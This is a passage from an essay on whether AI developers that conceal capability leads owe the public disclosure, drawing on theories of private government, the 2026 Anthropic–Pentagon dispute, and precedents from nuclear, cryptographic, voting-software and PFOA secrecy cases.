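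The developer might argue that it owes the public no explanation. In a handout, Lazar says that the powerful owe explanations to those on whose behalf, or by whose licence, they act, and a company acts for its investors. MINT Lab, Lazar's research group, describes this as a requirement on "governing power", and the developer has not tried to govern anyone. These arguments have some force while the model only does research. They are weaker if the company could alter the state's records whenever it wished, because the objections Lazar wants the powerful to overcome include those based on collective self-determination, the community's ability to run its own affairs.

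Explanations may also fail if the gap in ability grows too large. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and lists non-domination as one of six standards for judging authority when that assumption does not hold. The company in the thought experiment has not reached that point. Legislators can understand what it means to be able to break into a network, even if they could not follow how the model does it.

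Another response is to spread the power more widely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that democracies should rely on plurality, because authoritarian rivals will always be better at centralising. It accepts that companies cannot responsibly give everyone access to capabilities that would help make a pathogen. The same caution applies to capabilities for breaking into government networks. Giving the model to four more companies might only leave citizens dominated by five companies instead of one. Republicans favour dividing power when those who share it can restrain one another. A second company could restrain the first by helping the government repair the networks that the first could breach, but it would have to know that they needed repair.

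## Whether an AI developer is a kind of government

Citizens can object to being at a developer's mercy without calling it a government. If it is one, though, they can ask for more than protection, because people expect those who govern them to give reasons, answer challenges and be open about what they are doing.

### Orders, sanctions and nobody's business

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015), in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, the lectures behind her book *Private Government* (2017), describes the ordinary workplace as a kind of government, one that she says most Americans work under. In her account, almost everyone there has a superior to obey. Superiors can change their orders without notice, read workers' email and tell them what to wear. Workers don't elect their superiors and can't remove them, and the usual punishment for disobedience is losing one's job,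 which Anderson likens to exile.

By her definition, government exists wherever some people have the authority to give others orders, backed by sanctions, in at least one area of life, so the state is only one example. In seventeenth-century England, church courts fined parishioners and guilds jailed their members, and people called this government in the literal sense.

A government can be private to some people and not to others, just as a club's accounts are private to outsiders but not to its members. It is private to the people it governs if it treats its orders and punishments as none of their business, so that they have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. A state can therefore be a private government, as absolute monarchies were, and a publicly traded company may be one to its workers.

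A frontier developer governs its staff in this sense much as other large employers do. It can order an engineer not to mention an internal model and dismiss her if she does. Its relation to outsiders fits only part of the definition, because the company has not ordered them to do anything. A concealed capability lead is still extremely private, since outsiders don't know about it, have no say in it and cannot hold anyone to account for it.

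An AI developer has some government-like power over its customers. Its terms of use forbid certain things, and it can close the accounts of people who do them. But these rules cover a small area of life, and a model that stays inside the company has no customers.

If a developer told ministers to drop a bill or lose their pension records, it would be giving orders backed by sanctions, which would make it a government by Anderson's definition. Until it gives such orders, it only has the means to govern. Republican theorists would say that having those means already makes people unfree because it subjects them to domination, but domination does not require a government.

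### Votes for workers, charters from the state

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985) that whatever justifies democracy in the state also justifies it in the firm. In his view, the members of an association all have a right to take part in decisions that bind them if they are about equally qualified to judge what is good for them. He denied that owning shares in a company gives someone a right to rule the people who work there, even if it entitles them to its profits.

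Dahl's conclusion does little for outsiders. If every employee of a frontier developer had one vote, they might decide more cautiously than the directors do. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have told Axios that they doubt their companies' strongest models are safe to release. But many employees also own shares that will be worth more if the company stays ahead. The employees could vote unanimously to hide the company's lead from everyone else, and the firm would still be democratic in Dahl's sense.

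Ciepley's argument in *Beyond Public and Private* (2013) does extend to outsiders. He rejects the view that a corporation is only a set of contracts between private people, because the state grants both its legal personhood and its managers' authority. Incorporation also has effects that investors could not easily arrange by contract. For example, a pedestrian hit by a company's lorry has no contract with the company, but limited liability normally prevents her from claiming the shareholders' personal assets. Ciepley concludes that corporations are neither simply private nor simply public, since private people organise and finance them using powers granted by the state.

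A company can act in its own name only because the state has made it a legal person. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a legislature has no business attaching conditions to what companies do. It is less helpful in deciding which conditions to attach, since a soft-drink maker is a legal person in the same way an AI developer is. The worrying power comes from the model rather than the corporate charter, so the public would have just as much reason to worry if a few rich founders trained the same model as a partnership without limited liability.

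### Everyone affected or everyone commanded

Philosophers usually give one of two answers to the question of who is owed a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes only those who have to obey it. The two groups overlap heavily for most laws, but hardly at all when a company conceals a capability lead large enough to threaten a government.

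| Group | Does the hidden lead affect them? | Does the developer command them? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Yes | Yes, at work |
| Customers for its public models | Yes | Only through the terms of use |
| Other citizens of its country | Yes | No |
| People abroad | Probably | No |
| Rival developers | Yes | No |

The all-affected principle gives a say to nearly everyone, including rivals who would like the company to fail. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) has a well-known counterexample, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will affect all their lives, but they don't get to vote on it. Robert Goodin, who is much more sympathetic to the principle, pointed out in 2007 that nobody can tell who a decision will affect before knowing what the options are and which one will win. He concluded that the principle should cover everyone who might be affected, but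 no company could operate that way, because it comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything.

The all-subjected principle is too narrow. A company that secretly removed a woman from the electoral roll would not have commanded her to do anything, so the principle would not give her a say in what the company did.

A better approach is to start from the say that citizens already have in what the state does, which both principles grant them because they must obey it. A developer reduces the value of that say if it can secretly alter the state's records, or if it hides from legislators a fact that bears heavily on the laws they are making. Citizens can object to this without claiming a right to vote on the company's plans. The same reasoning covers people abroad if the model could break into their government's networks. It gives the developer's rivals no special claim, because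 losing customers to a better product doesn't reduce the value of anyone's vote.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over whether a private company may limit what the military does with its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through its contracts, because it could not directly see how the military used the models and could not shut them down.

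In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

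Both sides claimed to be defending democracy. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, but said that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Anthropic also believed that AI had enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

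Hegseth's claim rests on an election, which counts for a lot but does not settle every question about surveillance. Congress and the courts also set limits on surveillance, and a promise to stay within the law is worth less if the law is out of date. Anthropic's claim rests on values that elections are supposed to protect. But nobody authorised the company to decide what those values require, and a developer with worse judgement could make the same argument.

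Anthropic didn't need that authority to refuse. A seller that declines to supply something is not governing the buyer, and Hegseth himself said that the department had many other vendors. The department's Under Secretary Emil Michael made the more serious charge that Anthropic had asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. Still, officers would understandably not want to call a supplier for permission during a war.

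The number of vendors matters a great deal. If Anthropic had been so far ahead that the country could not be defended without its model, its refusal would in effect have set defence policy. A large enough capability lead brings a seller's ordinary right to refuse much closer to the veto that Hegseth complained of.

The courts have given Anthropic one win and one loss. On 27 August the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it due process, though the department remained free to buy AI elsewhere. A separate designation, under a 2018 law on procurement security, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained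 risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, so each side has now accused the other of holding unchecked power. On 20 November, with the request undecided and the designation still in force, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.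 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

These rulings are about procurement, free speech and fair procedure, so they don't settle which side had the better claim to speak for democracy. But the two sides were able to argue that question in front of reporters, voters and judges because it was public knowledge what Anthropic was refusing to do. Nobody could have that argument about a model that only its developer knew existed. Anthropic was more open than that about its Mythos model. According to the California order, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies before making the model available externally, while it was suing the government.

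### "They can always leave"

Defenders of companies reply that workers and customers, unlike citizens, can leave. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a version of this argument in a commentary published with Anderson's lectures in *Private Government*. He thinks that employers who have to compete for workers and protect their reputations have good reason to treat people decently.

Anderson answers that most people who leave one workplace dictatorship have to join another. A right to emigrate may make rulers behave better, but they are still rulers. Her answer is less convincing for AI researchers than for warehouse workers, because several rich companies want the researchers' skills.

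OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, but he soon returned after staff threatened to resign and investors applied pressure. Cohen and Suzor (2024) point out in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that the board was supposed to protect the company's public mission. The employees' power to leave was a real check, but they used it to overrule the body that was meant to look after outsiders. That check will weaken as AI does more of their work.

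Outsiders cannot opt out of an AI developer's power, because a person who cancels her subscription is just as exposed to what the company can do with its internal model as she was before. Customers, staff and investors can discipline a company by taking their money or labour elsewhere, but only if they know what it is doing. A company that hides a lead in capabilities escapes most of this discipline, and investors who did learn of the lead might well reward the company.

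A much stronger objection is that companies give orders to few people. This is true, so a developer with an unused lead is not a government of the general public in Anderson's sense. It is like a government in a more limited way, because it may be able to change matters that a political community is entitled to decide, while treating this ability as nobody else's business. The analogy is strongest for a developer with a decisive lead and very weak for one whose internal model is slightly better at writing code.

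### Contesting decisions without voting on them

Even if the analogy holds, it doesn't follow that the public should run the company. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against broad public participation. He thinks that most decisions about AI don't need democratic approval to be legitimate, and that participation would duplicate the work of existing laws and agencies. Participation also takes time and money, so it favours people who have both, and those who take part may overlook what matters to everyone else. He adds that it isn't the right remedy for many of the injustices that lead people to demand it. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

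Much of this is persuasive about ordinary AI products, since decisions such as how a chatbot formats its answers don't need a public vote. It is less persuasive about a concealed lead in AI capabilities. A company that could change who governs a country comes much closer to exercising the kind of power that needs democratic approval, and existing agencies can hardly make public participation redundant if they don't know about the model. His points about cost and unequal participation apply in both cases.

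Cohen and Suzor argue that the public needs contestability as well as participation, meaning that people outside a company can challenge its decisions and the company has to respond. This could strengthen the public's position without asking everyone to take part. They are also wary of participation that companies organise themselves. The company usually decides what to ask and whether to follow the advice. When Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude, for example, the company was still in charge of the process.

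Their example of how this can work is robodebt, an Australian government scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. People exposed it through complaints, a social media campaign, press reports that began with a whistleblower, class actions and official inquiries. None of these people had a vote on the scheme, and few could have stopped it alone.

Cohen and Suzor list three things that contestation requires: people must be able to organise, several bodies must share power so that each can check the others, and outsiders need information that does not come only from the company. They focus mainly on AI that companies sell or use on the public, whose faults people can discover for themselves, as Robodebt's victims could when they received letters. The public gets no such notice about a model used only inside a company, so independent information has to come first.

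### Reasons, challenges and disclosure

If a developer's lead makes it enough like a government, it should have to give reasons for how it uses and conceals that lead. It would have to explain why withholding this information from these people for this long serves a purpose that they could accept. General statements about safety or competition would not be enough. Cohen and Suzor think OpenAI's board looked arbitrary in 2023 partly because it never gave the people concerned clear and specific reasons for dismissing Altman. Outsiders could not tell whether it had good ones.

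Those reasons would also have to be open to challenge before someone the company cannot dismiss. Companies have a poor record of tolerating critics they have appointed. Google dissolved an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members, and most of the ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned after the company failed to consult it about drones armed with tasers. Cohen and Suzor borrow a better model from the pharmaceutical industry, where a production manager needs the chief executive's signature to overrule an adverse finding by quality control. At an AI developer, a safety officer might report that the research speedup had passed the company's threshold. A chief executive who wanted to tell the public otherwise would have to sign a statement explaining why, and an outside body could read it and demand a correction.

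Neither standard means much unless the developer also discloses its lead, at least in outline, while there is still time to change course.

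## Earlier disputes over private secrets that mattered to the state

Long before AI, states sometimes wanted private parties to keep what they knew secret, and outsiders sometimes wanted them to disclose it. Disputes over nuclear physics, cryptography, software used for public functions and industrial pollution each resemble the problem of concealed AI capabilities in some respects.

### From fission results to a magazine article

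In early 1939 physicists learned that uranium atoms can split and release energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that this might lead to a bomb and asked colleagues to keep their measurements out of the journals, where German scientists would read them. A few university laboratories held the secret, and no government had asked them to keep it. The plan soon failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. A second attempt went better in 1940, when journals sent papers on uranium to a committee of American scientists and authors agreed to hold back results that might help make a weapon. The discoverers of plutonium wrote up their work in 1941 but did not publish it until 1946.

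In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. An AI developer that suddenly stopped publishing on one subject would also risk revealing what it was trying to hide.

The physicists were like an AI developer that withholds details to keep them from attackers, and they could have announced their secrecy policy without undermining it. But their silence gave them no power over anyone, and they told an elected government what they feared in a letter that Szilard helped write and Albert Einstein signed. It reached President Roosevelt in October 1939.

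After the war, Congress replaced the physicists' discretion with a law, the Atomic Energy Act. Officials normally make information secret by deciding to classify it, but under the Act all data on certain subjects, such as the design of nuclear weapons, is secret unless officials declassify it, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations explains that people call such information "born classified".

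The rule was tested in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that public facts could become secret once somebody put them together, not that Morland had seen classified documents. Judge Robert Warren found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, and stopped the magazine from publishing it. That September a newspaper printed similar material by someone else, which left the government with nothing to protect, and the case ended.

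The government's lawsuit also helped confirm the article's accuracy. The defence secretary stated in an affidavit that Morland had the basic principles right, and the House Committee on Government Operations wondered why officials had dropped their usual policy of not commenting on such articles. An Energy Department official nevertheless told Congress that the law had worked. Representative Paul McCloskey suggested that it was the threat of using the law that had worked, and the department's lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true". The committee could not investigate much further because a court order still covered key documents and witnesses declined to discuss a case that might lead to prosecutions.

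The Atomic Energy Act is at least a public rule about what may be secret. A similar law for AI would keep dangerous methods secret, but it might also prohibit a developer from warning voters about what its model could do. It would also be hard to enforce, because the government cannot classify a capability that a developer has concealed from it. In 1979, by contrast, the government had been building hydrogen bombs for decades and could see at once that Morland's account of them was right.

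### The NSA and academic cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s it had little domestic competition until Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the principles behind modern cryptography. Although they had used no classified material, the agency regarded their technique as classified, according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). In this dispute, the state wanted secrecy for discoveries that the researchers wanted to publish.

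In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's papers, warning that publishing on codes might break laws against arms trafficking. He gave only his home address, and the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) notes that a Senate committee later found he had acted on his own. A Stanford lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal but, as Hellman remembers it, added that the university could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented two students' papers at a conference that October, with the students standing on stage with him. The government took no action.

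NSA director Bobby Ray Inman wanted powers like those in the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NSA's own history, his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was worried about academic freedom.

The agency did have power over inventors who applied for patents. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets an agency head silence an applicant if the agency head believes disclosure would harm national security. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the armed forces' patent board had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was justified. In 1978 the NSA had an order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. After the press reported on the case, the agency found that the material had already been published.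 In another case, Inman's reviewers disagreed about whether a device for scrambling radio conversations needed secrecy, and he chose to err on the side of security.

The NSA could also influence research through funding. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, including one from Ron Rivest, who used the money to help develop RSA, an encryption method that became standard on the internet. According to the NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". When Rivest's colleague Leonard Adleman applied, the NSA offered to fund his work instead. Adleman refused because he feared the agency would classify it, and he eventually got a grant from the foundation.

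As a last resort, Inman asked researchers to submit papers voluntarily before publishing them. The agency cleared about 93% of them, according to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, a 1989 news story. The paper in the headline was by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher who had been one of the students on stage with Hellman. Someone else distributed it over a computer network without Merkle's approval and faced no criminal charge. The review system lasted about ten years, until cryptography had too many uses for one agency to monitor.

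The damage was smaller than Inman had feared, because the new methods caught on slowly and the NSA encountered less encrypted foreign traffic than it had projected. He later told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would have asked how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies. By then he was worried about the theft of secrets such as designs for the F-35 fighter jet. A 1982 review of the wider conflict had already concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken the country, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

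The parallel with AI is limited because Hellman's group was hiding nothing. His case supports openness about methods in a field where public criticism improves everyone's defences, but it offers little guidance on whether a company must reveal a capability it would rather keep to itself.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

By contrast, when the NSA's dispute with AI companies began, the companies were already keeping their discoveries quiet. They had not always done so. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

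The companies treated their later findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

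Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the operators of national security systems to switch to quantum-resistant standards faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The secret had been kept for months until that week. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks between the Trump administration and the companies went back to the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

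The administration also asked them to pause this research. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. But Reuters' sources, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

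The statement is a good example of second-order disclosure. People now know that weaknesses exist and how to protect themselves, but not where the weaknesses are. The companies and the government have a strong reason to withhold those details, because attackers could exploit them before everyone has switched. The months of silence are harder to judge. Someone who recorded encrypted messages in the summer may be able to read them later, so people whose secrets must last for years would have benefited from an earlier warning. Without the dates of the discoveries, outsiders cannot tell how long the companies and the government waited.

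The government's own role was even more secret. The public learned of the pause from anonymous sources. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He says this is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He approves of how the government handled the encryption problem but says it is not entirely clear why the government hides the heavier regulation.

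The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and let the agency see important findings first. The agency has a conflict of interest. A weakness that threatens American banks may also let the NSA read foreign messages, which would give it a reason to delay telling anyone else.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues that the government can be careful about disclosure without slowing research. She welcomes coordination between the companies and security agencies, and accepts that they may need time to fix a weakness before announcing it. But people trust ciphers because they have survived attacks, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption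 products, so she has a stake in the matter, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

The companies cited Goldwasser's argument with approval in their statement, even though their own research had reportedly stopped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating and said that the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." According to one of Reuters' sources, the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause used up almost two-thirds of that lead.

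This episode shows that the complaint about power is distinct from the complaint about ignorance. The companies reported a dangerous capability to a government that could question and restrain them, which goes a long way towards answering the complaint about power. But voters and most legislators still knew nothing about it, and the state now shared the companies' secret and had its own interest in keeping it.

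### Voting machines and risk scores

In the disputes over nuclear weapons and codes, the state wanted secrecy for security. It has also defended private secrets because it had bought software and the company selling it would not show anyone how the software worked.

In *Secrecy and Unaccountability* (2007), David Levine argued that private firms that supply public infrastructure, such as voting machines, do the state's work and should therefore meet public standards of openness, even if they lose some trade secrets. A dispute over this kind of secrecy arose in Florida after November 2006, when electronic voting machines in Sarasota County recorded no choice in a congressional race for about 18,000 voters. The Democratic candidate, Christine Jennings, lost by 369 votes and asked to have experts examine the machines' source code. The judge refused in order to protect the manufacturer's trade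 secrets. Experts working for the state did examine the code and found no fault that explained the missing votes, but Jennings's own experts could not check the code to confirm this.

North Carolina had been stricter the year before, requiring voting machine manufacturers to deposit their code with the state. Diebold, a large manufacturer, said it could not hand over software that belonged to other companies, and left the state's market.

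In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected to the use of a secret formula in his sentencing. A Wisconsin court had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit more crimes. Its maker kept the weight given to each factor as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because he could check the answers entered into the program and because the score was not the only basis for the sentence. But it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the program's limits, including the secrecy of its formula.

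Rebecca Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), argued that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets from defendants in criminal cases. Courts can order a company to show its code to the defence and forbid the defence from sharing it. A defendant is rarely a business rival, so the company usually loses little. Her solution would also suit some disputes over AI, because it lets a person with a strong claim see the evidence without the evidence becoming public.

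Jennings knew that the machines had counted the votes, and Loomis knew that a program had scored him. Both wanted the contents of a shallow secret, one they already knew existed. Citizens facing a concealed AI capability need much less detail than Jennings and Loomis wanted, but they have no court case in which to ask for it. Levine's argument also doesn't apply to a developer that uses its model only for its own research, because such a developer isn't doing the state's work.

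### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 it found that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her unborn child, and from 1984 it detected the chemical in local tap water. DuPont's silence made this a deep secret, because residents had no reason to test their water for a substance most of them had never heard of. The Toxic Substances Control Act, passed in 1976, already required manufacturers to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they learned that a chemical may present a substantial risk to health or the environment.

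DuPont's secret came out by accident. Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose cattle were dying near a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999. The lawsuit gave his lawyer, Robert Bilott, access to the company's files, and in 2001 Bilott sent the EPA what he had found. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The EPA called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained.

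The $16.5 million was less than 1% of DuPont's profit that year. Spread over the 20 years of silence from 1981 to 2001, it comes to about $800,000 a year, which is unlikely to deter a company of that size. Private lawsuits cost much more. A panel of scientists set up under an earlier settlement linked PFOA to six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. In 2017, DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

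Like a developer with a hidden capability lead, DuPont had information that regulators needed for their decisions and that outsiders could hardly discover for themselves. The duty to report applied only to what a company knew, so a company could avoid reporting by not investigating. A similar duty for AI would have the same weakness.

But DuPont was hiding harm, while a lead in AI may not have harmed anyone yet. Telling people about polluted water gives little help to rivals and none to attackers, so DuPont had no respectable reason for secrecy to weigh against the public's interest. AI developers often have such a reason. DuPont's knowledge also gave it no power over the state except the ability to delay regulation.

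### The closest precedent

Governments usually tried to keep private knowledge secret when it affected national security, though in other cases they punished secrecy, as the EPA did when DuPont withheld what it knew. Most of the pressure for disclosure came from private parties, including academics, a magazine, a losing candidate, a prisoner and a farmer. Courts did not reliably help them. Tennant's lawsuit exposed DuPont's files, but judges ruled in favor of secrecy against *The Progressive*, Jennings and Loomis.

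The disputes differ in ways that matter for AI.

| Secret | Did outsiders know it existed? | Would revealing the details help attackers? | Did it give its holder power over others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939–40 | A few guessed | Yes | No |
| Hydrogen bomb design, 1979 | Yes | Yes | Not the magazine |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | Not for months | Yes | Potentially, a great deal |
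| Voting code and risk formulas | Yes | Perhaps, for voting code | Some |
| Risks of PFOA | No | No | Very little |
| A concealed AI capability lead | No | Yes, for some methods | Potentially, a great deal |

The closest precedent is the cryptography dispute of 2026, because AI companies had used unreleased models to find something that could threaten a whole country, and for months almost nobody outside the companies knew. DuPont's case is a better guide to what happens when a company tells nobody, since Anthropic and OpenAI did tell the government, whatever else they withheld.

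Even the cryptography case is an imperfect comparison. Announcing a weakness in a cipher lets people start switching to a better cipher, and once they have switched, the weakness loses most of its value to attackers. A developer that announces a research speedup still has the speedup, and people who hear about it have no comparable way to protect themselves.

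## The case for asking no more of AI developers than of other companies

In these disputes, the law never made a private company reveal an ability simply because it was powerful. DuPont had to report a danger to health, and North Carolina wanted the code for voting machines because they counted the state's votes. A developer that has harmed nobody and does no work for the government can fairly ask why the law should treat it differently from any other company with a valuable secret.

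On this position, a developer would still have to be honest with its investors, sell safe products and obey the criminal law, as every company must. It would owe the public nothing more just because it works on AI. Google and Apple changed how people find news and argue about politics, and no law made them announce how good their prototypes were. Defenders would say that a new duty to disclose gives the government power over private research now to prevent a harm nobody has yet suffered. If a developer breaks into a network or defrauds a buyer, ordinary law can punish it.

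### Secrecy pays for research

A company that has to show rivals its research may never recover what it spent, because copying a result usually costs much less than finding it. Suppose a developer spends $100 million finding a better way to train models, and the method earns it $15 million a month until rivals have it too. If rivals need ten months to catch up, the developer earns $150 million, a profit of $50 million. If a disclosure rule lets them catch up in five, it earns $75 million and loses $25 million. A developer that expects this won't do the research, so nobody gets the better method.

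These invented figures apply only if the rule reveals the method. If the developer had to report only how much faster its research had become, rivals would have a reason to look for the method but would still have to find it themselves. If the report saved them one month instead of five, the developer would still earn $135 million.

Companies can also recoup research costs through patents instead of secrecy. A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for about 20 years in return for publishing how it works. Patents suit training methods badly because a company can rarely tell how a rival trained its model, so developers have a good reason to keep their methods secret. That reason does little to justify keeping the results secret.

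The reward for reaching superintelligence first may also be too large for a reporting duty to discourage much research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that AI companies will earn much more in the long run by getting there first than by getting more use out of their current models. If he is right, they will keep doing the research even if they have to report their progress.

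The argument also assumes that the public wants AI research to go as fast as possible, but not even all developers want that. Patel reports that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed making companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. Anyone who supports such a delay has little reason to object to a disclosure rule merely because it would discourage some research, though they could still object that it would discourage only the companies that obey it.

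### Helping rivals and hostile states

Anthropic relied on a version of that objection when it redacted METR's evidence to avoid accelerating other developers. But METR could freely publish its main conclusions, so Anthropic evidently did not think the rough size of its speedup was too dangerous to reveal.

A more worried developer might object that news of a lead can do harm even if the methods stay secret. The Soviet physicist Flyorov learned something important just from a gap in the journals, and a foreign government would learn more from an official figure. If it heard that an American company was months away from a decisive lead, it might try to steal the model or sabotage the data centre before the company got there. Rival companies might skip safety tests to catch up.

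This is a serious argument against public disclosure, but a much weaker one against reporting to officials in confidence, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the weaknesses they found in cryptography. A confidential report still carries some risk, because officials leak and foreign spies target them. But a developer that trusts several thousand employees with the fact of its lead would have trouble explaining why telling a dozen officials with security clearance is too risky.

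Secrecy also works best against the people with the fewest ways around it. A foreign intelligence service can bribe an engineer or break into the company's servers, but an ordinary member of parliament can't. A developer that tells nobody about its lead may therefore hide it from its own legislature but not from the governments it was worried about.

### Capability is not power

An AI model affects a country only once somebody uses it, and most uses depend on people who are slow to change how they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general view of AI on observations like this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate, superintelligent species.

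The latest version of this view appears in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which argues that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. In the paper's medical example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients will still have to wait through years of clinical trials. By the same reasoning, a developer with a model far ahead of everyone else's has roughly the power of a drug company with a promising molecule. It might eventually become very rich, but it first needs the cooperation of many other people.

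Kapoor and colleagues concede a good deal to the other side. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They criticise people who treat a bottleneck as the end of the discussion instead of asking whether it could be eased, for example by making drug testing faster. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and STABL, the non-profit they were announcing, will try to measure progress towards it.

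Kapoor and colleagues doubt the usual ways of measuring AI progress. Most evaluations use tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. METR's estimate for Anthropic is consistent with this gap because it covers only tasks with a clear goal. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also consistent with it, because mathematicians can check a proof.

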